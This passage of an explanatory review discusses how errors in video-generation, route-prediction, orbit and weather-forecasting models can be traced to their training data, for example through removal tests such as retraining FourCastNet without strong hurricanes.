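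### Filling a gap in the training speeds

In the next experiment, Kang and colleagues built training sets of 200,000 clips each, leaving out a band of middle speeds. One set contained only speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When a model trained on this set was given a ball moving at a speed in between, the ball in the generated video sped up or slowed down towards one of the two speed ranges in the training set.

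The researchers then either narrowed the gap or put back some of the missing speeds. The model now got most of the intermediate speeds right. Since the architecture and the number of clips stayed the same, the missing speeds caused the error.

Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based": on an unfamiliar input, the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a general rule.

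### A slow ball that turns round

The clearest traced error comes from two models trained on fast balls, with speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. The first model trained only on balls moving from left to right. The second also trained on mirrored copies, a routine way to add variety to a dataset, so its training data had balls moving in both directions. The researchers then gave both models slow balls moving right at 1.0 to 2.5.

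The first model always kept the ball moving to the right but tended to make it too fast. The second model occasionally reversed the ball's direction immediately after the three given frames.

Only the model trained on the mirrored clips sends balls backwards, and the two models are otherwise the same, so the clips are a cause of the reversal. With a fixed number of training steps, mirroring also leaves fewer steps for rightward motion, but that alone wouldn't teach a model to move balls left. The mirrored clips are realistic, since a ball can roll left as easily as right, and they mislead the model only because it has no examples of slow balls.

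Showing that the model copied a particular clip is harder. Kang and colleagues suggest that a reversed clip may be the closest match for a slow ball, but it can't be the closest by velocity alone. A ball moving right at 1.0 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward training clip and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one, so a model that always copied the nearest velocity would never reverse the ball. But over three frames, a ball at this speed moves only a seventh of the width of the smallest training ball. The frames may look enough like both kinds of clip for the random starting noise to determine which kind the model copies. That would also explain why the reversals were only occasional.

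The experiment therefore supports attributing the reversals to the mirrored clips as a group. To attribute them to a few specific clips, researchers would have to remove those clips, retrain, and find that the reversals became rarer than after removing the same number of other mirrored clips. Influence scores, which researchers have also calculated for real video, could help them choose which clips to remove.

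A later experiment controls more tightly how often a model sees each kind of example. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) describes training sets in which 5 per cent of the samples always follow a rare rule, while the share following a common rule rises from 5 to 20 to 80 per cent. If errors on the rare rule grow, a drop in rare examples can't be the reason. But the share of all other samples falls from 90 to 15 per cent, so a careful test would also need to rule out that decrease as the cause.

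### Which features decide the match

If a model imitates similar examples, its errors depend on what counts as similar. Kang and colleagues tested this by setting pairs of features against each other. For colour and shape, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a moving red square. Immediately after those frames, the square turned into a red ball. Blue balls turned into blue squares. The model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases.

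Similar tests of the other pairs gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape. When two features conflicted, the model tended to keep the one earlier in this list and change the other to fit the training examples.

The strength of the effect varied between pairs of features. In tests with a continuous range of values, colour had a large effect on speed but only a slight effect on size. When size and speed conflicted, the model usually kept both as given. In a control with only red balls, where colour could not conflict with anything, predictions stayed accurate even for extreme sizes and speeds. This suggests that the link between colour and the other features in the training clips caused the drift.

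Kang and colleagues suggest that the model usually keeps an object's colour rather than its shape because changing the colour would alter more of the picture. Recolouring an object alters nearly all its pixels, while turning a square into a ball alters only the corners. To check this, they repeated the colour and shape test with balls and rings, since filling in a ring also changes many pixels. The model no longer always kept the colour. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

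The order stayed the same with a compressor from another video model. Even so, the ring result suggests that the training objective matters as well as the data. A model penalised more heavily for changing shapes might train on the same red balls and blue squares and still keep the red square's shape.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict scenes that combine familiar objects in new ways. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and collided. That gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers held back ten for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the rest, with 100,000 clips per combination. Even the set of six included every pair of object types. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible.

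| Model | Combinations in training | Training clips | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| Larger | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| Larger | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| Smaller | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than volume. The results suggest this, since 0.6 million clips were enough for good predictions on familiar combinations. But variety and volume rose together, so the table can't separate their effects. A direct test would compare 0.6 million clips of six combinations with 0.6 million clips of sixty. The data also aren't the only cause, since a smaller model trained on the same clips produced more than twice as many implausible videos (last row).

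In a simpler experiment on new combinations, the training clips showed balls colliding with each other and, separately, a ball bouncing off a wall. The model combined the two events correctly when the bouncing ball was red, but when no bouncing clip contained a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision. Kang and colleagues think the model was imitating clips without a red ball.

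### Errors that come from the architecture

Changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed can show that the data contribute to an error. Changing only the architecture can also show whether it contributes. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained models on clips of five balls bouncing around a box. They compared a standard video diffusion model, which generates all the frames together, with versions that generate a few frames at a time, in order.

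As the clips got longer and the balls collided more often, the standard model made larger errors in how the balls moved from one moment to the next, while the most sequential version stayed nearly as accurate. With a single ball, the two did equally well at every length. Adding layers also helped the standard model, but adding denoising steps beyond about 50 did not. Diaz Chao and colleagues argue that each collision depends on the one before, so the model has to compute them in sequence. They prove that denoising steps don't provide this sequential computation when the future is fully determined.

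This can't explain the slow ball that turns round, because a single ball has no chain of collisions. It may explain some of the failures in scenes with many objects. In those tests, the larger model had 28 layers and the smaller one had 12, but the larger model was also wider, so the improvement can't be attributed to depth alone. To show that the data caused the five-ball errors, researchers would have to train the standard architecture on a different set of collision clips and find that the errors disappear.

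Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, trace another kind of failure to attention, the mechanism by which each part of a video draws on information from other parts. They studied clips of a falling basketball generated by Wan2.1, a pretrained text-to-video model. Early in denoising, each frame contains several possible positions for the ball. Because of how the model encodes position, each region attends mostly to the same place in other frames. If a few frames settle on a bad position first, the ball in neighbouring frames shifts towards it and may end up hanging in the air.

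The researchers weakened this effect by changing the encoding during the first few denoising steps. They also fine-tuned the model on videos chosen to show physical laws. The scores below measure physical common sense on VideoPhy, a benchmark of 343 test cases.

| Version of Wan2.1 | Physics score |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned on physics videos | 35.6% |
| Changed position encoding | 39.9% |
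| Both | 42.0% |

Changing either the data or the architecture improved the score. Making both changes gained 12.5 points, less than the 16.6-point sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they fix some of the same errors. For those errors, there may be no single answer to whether the data or the architecture is the cause. The cart model's error was similarly ambiguous, since either removing log B or choosing a different loss would have corrected its prediction.

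### Information that never reaches the video

A model may also contain the right information and still generate the wrong motion. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for such information with probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activations. In the best of three pretrained video generators, probes distinguished physically possible clips from impossible ones with about 81 per cent accuracy. Probes fitted to the compressed video alone did no better than chance. With Kang and colleagues' clips of falling balls, the researchers could also read the ball's starting speed from all three generators, though less precisely from the smallest.

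Esmati and colleagues call this evidence correlational, since information that a probe can read may play no part in generating the video. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three larger generators and found information about speed, momentum and gravity in the activations. They could also reverse a rolling ball in the generated video by adjusting the activations along the direction their probe had found.

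These findings are compatible with copying. A model could encode that a ball is slow and still generate fast motion, because it never trained on a slow ball. Probes could show where copying happens in Kang and colleagues' two models. If both encode the slow ball as moving right, the mirrored clips affect how the second model continues the motion rather than how it encodes the opening frames. Whichever stage they affect, the clips would still be a cause of the reversal.

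### Larger models since 2024

Kang and colleagues' largest model had 456 million weights, so their result on scale applies to small models trained on a narrow range of clips. They also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained generator, on clips of constant motion. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside, so pretraining on internet video didn't make it accurate outside that range either.

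Copying the nearest case may not describe pretrained generators well. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) prompted three of them with specific physical conditions, mostly in text, and measured the resulting motion. The random seed for the starting noise often determined the result. With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 metres per second squared whether the request was for 5 or 15. With another seed, it produced about 7.1. If the models had copied the nearest familiar value, a request for unusually strong gravity should have produced the strongest gravity common in ordinary video.

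The copying explanation failed in all eight combinations of model and physical quantity that had enough usable clips, though the evidence for the seed's role was strong in only five. The generators were also older, and failing to follow a written request is different from mishandling motion shown in the opening frames. The training data might still determine which values the seeds produce. To find out, researchers would have to retrain a generator on clips with a different gravity and check whether each seed's value shifted.

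Newer models still make basic errors. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, tested nine image-to-video generators from September 2026 on balls rolling towards barriers higher than their starting point. A ball released from rest can't cross such a barrier, but the generated balls crossed 43 of 49 barriers. One generator, a version of Cosmos 3, had 16 billion weights, about 35 times as many as Kang and colleagues' largest model, and its balls crossed four of five. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, found that video models generally did worse on scenes that combined several physical laws than on scenes with only one.

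These tests show that scale hasn't removed the errors, but not which data caused them. Some of the causes lie outside training. For three of the nine generators, requesting a three-second clip instead of an eight-second one made gravity appear roughly six to seven times stronger in the same scene.

Changing how a model trains may help more than enlarging it. *PhysRVG* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve the physics of generated video. The pendulum training clips showed only simple cases, such as a single swinging ball, but in the published examples the model extended the motion to other setups. It's unclear from those examples whether the model learned a general rule, because similar pendulums might have been in its pretraining data.

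## Taxi routes in Manhattan: a wrong map learned from correct data

The wrong predictions of Kang and colleagues' video models often resembled a clip in the training data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports errors that match nothing in the training data. The study trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a taxi's next move in Manhattan. The training data included no map, so any map the models had was learned from the routes.

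The researchers took the pickup and drop-off points of real rides from early 2014 but generated the routes themselves, on a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training record gives the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contains the shortest route for each ride. A second adds random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, which gives several "shortest" routes for the same ride. The third replaces the rides with random walks from random intersections. Every direction in all three sets follows a real street.

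Given a start and destination they had not seen together, the models produced a valid route 96 to 99 per cent of the time. Of the routes from the shortest-route model, 97 per cent were the shortest possible.

### Testing for a coherent map

Predicting a legal next move is weak evidence that a model has learned a correct map, because many intersections allow the same moves. For example, intersection P might be two blocks from where a northbound avenue ends, and intersection Q three blocks. If we ignore side streets, north is the only legal move at both, so a model that confuses P with Q still gets the next move right.

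Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. Their compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Suppose one taxi reaches P by going east and then north, and another by going north and then east. The program generates 30 continuations after the first route and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. If the model accepts "north, north" after the first route but gives the last move a probability of only 0.5 per cent after the second, the pair fails.

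The distinction test checks whether the model tells different intersections apart. For example, going north three times is legal from Q but not from P. Recall is the share of such sequences that the model accepts after a route to Q and rejects after a route to P. A model that accepts three moves north from both places has a recall of 0 for this pair. Precision is the share of differences in the model's continuations that match real differences in the streets.

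### Low scores and impossible streets

The table also includes a detour test, in which a program sometimes replaces the model's chosen move with a random legal one and the model has to find its way from there.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
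| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model distinguished intersections almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. The compression score depends heavily on the 1 per cent threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, it rose to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11, so no threshold gave good scores on both tests. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test based on adversarial sequences that avoids such thresholds.

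To see what map the routes implied, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections. A program then rebuilt the street map from these routes, using real streets wherever it could and adding a new one only when a route made an illegal move. The random-walk model's map still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, the researchers added random errors to valid routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't simply random.

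### Which routes teach a better map

No training route contains a false street, so comparing the three training sets is more useful than looking for a faulty record. The random walks clearly gave the best results. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains this using the board game Othello, where games between two computers playing at random cover the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid. Tests of two existing Othello models fit this explanation, as the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98.

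The taxi comparison isolates the effect of the kind of training data less well than a removal test, because the training sets also differ in size. There were 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million noisy ones and 91 million random walks. The noisy-route and random-walk models make the better comparison because they shared an architecture, while the shortest-route model was much smaller. The noisy-route model processed about 8.4 billion tokens (single moves or place labels) in five passes through its data, and the random-walk model processed 4.7 billion in one pass. Too few training steps therefore can't explain the noisy-route model's low scores, though too few distinct routes might.

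The tests also favour the random-walk model because they reach each intersection by a random walk, and only that model was trained on such routes. A model with a true map would handle any legal route, but some of the gap between the models may come from unfamiliar test routes. Retraining on equal numbers of random walks and noisy shortest routes, and testing with both kinds, would separate these explanations.

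Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, did use equal numbers of examples, a million per model, on small grids. The model trained on random walks developed a coordinate-like map. By the eighth of its 12 layers, it could complete loops without the record of earlier directions. A model trained to find shortest paths depended on those directions in every layer. Further training with random walks as context helped it on larger grids but did not remove this dependence, so seeing random walks late had a different effect from starting with them. The models also had different tasks, so the routes may not fully explain the difference.

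Correct examples can also do harm, as the mirrored clips of rolling balls did. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) examines models that decide whether two points in a network are connected. A model with few layers can trace paths only up to a certain length, and training on many networks with longer paths pushes it towards a shortcut. When the researchers restricted training to networks within the model's capacity, a two-layer model gave correct answers on a new type of network. This comes close to a removal test in which the removed records are correct.

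### Getting lost on a good map

An illegal move can mean that the model represents the streets incorrectly, or that it represents them correctly but has the taxi in the wrong place. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activations and found mostly the second problem. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. Changing the encoded position usually changed the next move to match the new position. The activations also encoded the streets, though less accurately. Given an intersection and a move, the correct next intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of the streets tested.

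The model packs thousands of intersections into a small space, where their signals overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that other intersection but illegal where the taxi actually is. The program that rebuilt the map could not detect this error, so it drew a false street from the taxi's true position.

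When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent. They also checked 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test. In every pair, the model correctly placed both routes at the same intersection but failed later, during a difficult continuation. A low compression score is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong map than it first appears.

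This defence covers only the random walks. In the shortest-route and noisy-route models, the researchers could reliably read 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, respectively, and recovered few of the streets. They conclude that the training data appear to matter most for the quality of the map.

But the data alone don't determine what map a model learns. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same random walks with four different objectives, and their compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. The best model was also trained to predict its own next internal state. The model trained with the ordinary objective scored 0.65 after six passes through the data, compared with 0.50 after one pass in the original study, although other differences between the studies may have contributed.

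### From kinds of route to single routes

A coherence test uses only the finished model and the true map, so it can show that something is wrong with the model but can't identify which training routes are responsible. Comparing training sets can show whether a whole kind of route is responsible. Influence scores could rank single routes by their effect on one output, such as the probability of a particular illegal move.

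None of these taxi studies calculates influence scores, but Beckmann and colleagues' account suggests which routes might score high. If the model goes northwest because it has mistaken one intersection for another, it probably learned that move from routes through the other intersection. Deleting those routes would be a poor repair, since they are correct and teach a real street. Adding data may work better. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more positions that are at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination. These make up 0.1 per cent of the training data, but 5.4 per cent of the positions in the test with random pairs. If adding them reduced the slips more than adding as many ordinary walks, that would show that poor coverage was a cause.

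### Force laws from planetary orbits

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. All the orbits obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

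The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force, then used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of test data and got five different formulas, all wrong, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out distance, and none included both masses. When the researchers gave a simple comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

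Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But the samples were different sets of 1,000 points drawn from the same test data, and the fine-tuned model was the same throughout, so the changing formulas cannot show which training data produced which law. The formulas may also vary because of the search itself, which could return a different bad fit each time if no short formula describes the predictions. The control shows that the search works when the predictions are right, but not that it would give a stable answer for one complicated wrong rule.

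Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it can't work out distances or forces. In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues also found a relationship which implies that a model with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn their layout equally well.

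They then trained new models on simplified orbits, with continuous coordinates and some noise added to the inputs. A model given only the last two positions encoded the gravitational force almost exactly. One given 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse instead and predicted the orbits more accurately. An ellipse correctly describes a planet's path, so a model can fail a test of Newton's law without having learned anything false about where the planet will go.

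## Hurricane forecasts: retraining without the strongest storms

Researchers could make as much training data as they wanted for the bouncing balls, orbits and taxi routes by using simulators or other programs, but the real atmosphere has only one history. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues still ran a full removal test on a weather model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), retraining it without the strongest hurricanes to see whether it could forecast them. The "gray swan" in the title is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

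The model was FourCastNet, which takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid, predicts their values six hours later, and makes longer forecasts by rollout. It learns from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather on a grid by combining observations with a physical model. The original paper, *FourCastNet* (2022), includes a forecast of Hurricane Michael, which grew from a tropical depression to a Category 5 storm in about three days in 2018. The model predicted the rapid fall in pressure, although its training data ended in 2015. But those data contained many other violent storms, so the forecast doesn't show what the model would have done without them.

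This kind of test predates the current models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Scher and Messori on Lorenz-63, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. A neural network trained on the whole system reproduced it almost perfectly, but when part of the system was left out of training, the network did very badly on whichever part was left out.

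### Choosing the storms to remove

Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every snapshot of the global atmosphere in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere between 30°S and 30°N. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa. The median for a Category 3 storm in ERA5 is 987 hPa, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. Because FourCastNet predicts two steps ahead in its last stage of training, the researchers also removed the two snapshots before each of the removed ones, so that the model would never be trained to predict a strong storm. In total, they removed a quarter of the training data.

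Each snapshot covers the whole globe, so deleting one because of a typhoon also deletes that day's weather in Europe. To control for this wider loss of data, the researchers trained another version on a dataset of the same size, with the same mix of seasons. They made this dataset by deleting random snapshots that contained no strong tropical storm, so all the strong storms remained.

Two further versions were each retrained without the strong storms from just one ocean basin. About 51 per cent of the removed storms were in the western Pacific, and 9 per cent of the removed snapshots came from the North Atlantic. The approximate shares in the last two rows are based on these figures.

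| Version | Snapshots removed | Share of training data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0% |
| Random removal | Random ones without strong storms | 25% |
| No strong storms | Those with strong storms anywhere in the tropics | 25% |
| No Pacific storms | Those with strong storms in the western Pacific | About 13% |
| No Atlantic storms | Those with strong storms in the North Atlantic | About 2% |

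Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random weights so that chance differences between runs would not obscure the results. They released the weights of all 25 models. Each run took about a week on four graphics processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days. They chose FourCastNet partly because it takes much less computation to train than newer weather models.

### Twenty Category 5 storms

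The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, counting a storm as Category 5 if its central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. According to the study's *Supporting Information* (2025), 13 of these were in the western Pacific and four in the North Atlantic. One of the 20 never happened; the physical model behind ERA5 produced it by mistake.

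The forecasts began either a day before or a day after each storm passed the 988 hPa threshold. With 20 storms, five training runs and 51 slightly different starting states per storm, each version made 5,100 forecasts for each start time. These are far from 5,100 independent tests because many forecasts cover the same storm.

The difference is clearest for Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day in September 2023. Almost all forecasts by the full and random-removal models predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast by the model trained without strong storms had Lee weaken at first and then slowly recover, and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Removing the strong storms therefore raised the lowest predicted pressure by more than 10 hPa in nearly every comparison. A forecaster relying on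 that model would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts that began before the storm crossed the threshold, the version trained without strong storms predicted the first day of strengthening with some skill, but the predicted strengthening almost stopped near the limit of its training data. Its typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. In forecasts that began after the storm crossed the threshold, it predicted weakening, as if returning the pressure towards the range in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the rollout had become unstable and was about to break down.

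The three versions performed similarly on everything else. The *Supporting Information* shows similar errors in the storms' tracks, which depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. The versions were also about equally accurate for Category 1 and 2 storms and for global pressure patterns and winds. A developer who checked only the usual global scores would not have noticed that a quarter of the data, including every major hurricane, was missing.

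The random-removal model did as well as the full one, so the failure was caused by the absence of strong storms, not the size of the dataset. The comparison also serves as a test for missing records, since adding the strong storms back repairs the forecast.

The full model also underestimated the strength of the 20 storms, though by much less, and the experiment does not explain why. Part of the reason may be how the storms were selected. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average outcome, which is what squared-error training aims for, will be too low for events chosen because they turned out extreme. This effect can't account for the difference between FourCastNet's versions, since all of them were tested on the same storms. But it does mean that weak forecasts of extreme events are poor evidence of a gap in the training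 data when there is no retrained model for comparison.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failed forecasts broke a physical rule. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, the winds circling a cyclone should roughly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push that balances it. The storms in ERA5 obey this rule. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts by the full model and by the version without strong storms both violate it, to a similar degree. Since the full model violates the rule and still forecasts the storms fairly well, the violation is unlikely to be the main reason that the other version fails.

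### Strong storms from another ocean

The training data for the version without strong tropical storms still included very low pressures, because winter storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa and all of those on the remaining dates were kept. These storms didn't help the model forecast hurricanes. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour and have their strongest winds near the centre, while winter storms draw theirs from temperature contrasts and can combine very low pressure with modest winds. A search for unfamiliar values of a single variable would not have flagged a pressure of 970 hPa, even though the training data had no examples of that pressure together with the other features of a tropical cyclone.

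Training on strong tropical storms from other regions did help. The version trained without strong Pacific storms did much better on Pacific storms than the version trained without any strong storms, and the same was true for the Atlantic. Both regional versions predicted that every tested storm would strengthen, from either starting point, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, the version without strong Pacific examples was about as good as the full model. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so the model could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

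One region's data can thus substitute for another's, which makes it harder to assign blame or credit. An engineer who removed only the Atlantic storms would see a limited loss of accuracy and might conclude that the model hardly depends on strong storms. Removing only the Pacific storms would also understate the dependence. Removing both could reduce accuracy far more than the two separate results suggest, as with the correct readings in the cart's log A. How much the Atlantic storms contribute therefore depends on which other storms remain in the training data.

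The substitution was incomplete, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the single-basin versions did worse than the full model because they were trained on fewer intense storms. That explanation is plausible for the Pacific, which supplied about half of those storms, but less convincing for the Atlantic, because the version without Atlantic storms kept about 91 per cent of the strong-storm snapshots. The model may learn something specific to the Atlantic from that ocean's storms, but the test included only four of them, so the shortfall may not be reliable. Researchers could check whether the effect is specific to Atlantic storms by removing an equally small number of Pacific snapshots and seeing whether Atlantic forecasts worsen as much.

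### What the removed group leaves open

Sun and colleagues chose the storms by hand because they already suspected that rarity was the problem. A removal test can confirm a suspected cause, but it can't uncover one that nobody has thought of. Influence scores might do that by ranking training snapshots by their estimated effect on the predicted pressure of one hurricane. Researchers could partly check the ranking using the 25 released models.

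The group also combined Categories 3, 4 and 5, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that had seen Category 4 storms could forecast a Category 5. Nor does it show how many strong storms are enough. Putting them back in stages, first 1 per cent, then 5, then 20, would show how many are needed. Each new version, with five runs, would take 140 processor-days.

The choice of model also limits the finding. FourCastNet dates from 2022 and gives a single forecast for each starting state, while many newer models give a range of forecasts. Sun and colleagues expect the finding to apply to other models because those models learn in a similar way, but they present this as speculation.

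*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a removal test on a different kind of model, StormGen, which generates sequences of rainfall maps. The researchers withheld 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall, and many went beyond the boundary of the training data. StormGen's task was easier in one respect, because it was instructed to produce a storm of an extreme type, as defined from the training data. FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme. Generating some storms beyond the boundary is also different from predicting which real storm will cross it.

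### Rain in Dubai

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report that the city's airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the peak around the city was 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm between 1979 and 2021. Yet two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

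*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included two of the hurricane researchers, distinguishes two explanations for how this was possible. In extrapolation, a model learns from weaker storms around Dubai and extends the pattern to a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere. The training data contained many storms with similar dynamics that had produced as much rain or more in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

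The researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on edited data because retraining it from scratch without those storms would have cost too much. In ten years of training data, they capped rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. After fine-tuning, the model's five-day rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the right winds and pressure pattern, and its global accuracy on 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

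The experiment is strong evidence that rainfall records from far away can determine a forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence against extrapolation. Capping the rain trains GraphCast to predict at most 30 mm from heavy storms, rather than just removing what it had learned from them. Because GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere, this training could also overwrite a general rule that it had learned partly from weaker storms. The published comparison is with the original GraphCast, so some of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same ten years without the cap would show how much comes from the cap alone.

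Sun and colleagues also measured which parts of the input affected the predicted rain in Dubai, and found that GraphCast and AIFS both used information from thousands of kilometres away. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models learned from distant storms. The measurement shows which parts of the input weather the forecast depends on, whereas data attribution estimates which past weather in the training data shaped the model's weights.

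Models sometimes underpredicted heavy rain even when their training data contained relevant examples. The five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023 each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours, and GraphCast's training data contained one of 126 mm. Its five-day forecasts for those five events peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Blurring is a likely cause. If a model predicts a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once for rain that didn't fall and once for rain it missed, so training favours smooth forecasts. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Both forecasts used the same weights and training data, so missing examples can't explain why the five-day forecast was lower.

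### Newer models and winds that are still too weak

Since these experiments, developers have moved to models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. Messori and colleagues conclude in their review that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, but nearly all of that evidence comes from models that give a single forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 2022 weather that broke local records. The AI ensembles were better for heat and cold at almost every forecast length and margin over the record, though their advantage for wind shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts. This doesn't overturn the hurricane result, because a temperature that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another, so these models could also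 have learned from examples in other places.

The broadest recent comparison of cyclone forecasts, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026), tested three AI ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 storms of at least hurricane strength. FGN forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that qualified for scoring. An earlier version of GenCast, tested on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, did so for 68 per cent, and FourCastNet 3 did so for 58 per cent.

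FGN and both versions of GenCast still forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate range. Developers first trained FGN and the newer GenCast on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational analyses, where the storms are stronger. Even so, the predicted winds and pressures remained closer to those in ERA5. Fine-tuning seems to have worked in other respects, because the amount of fine detail in the predicted global wind and pressure maps was closer to that in the operational analyses than to that in ERA5. This makes general blurring a less obvious explanation for the weak winds.

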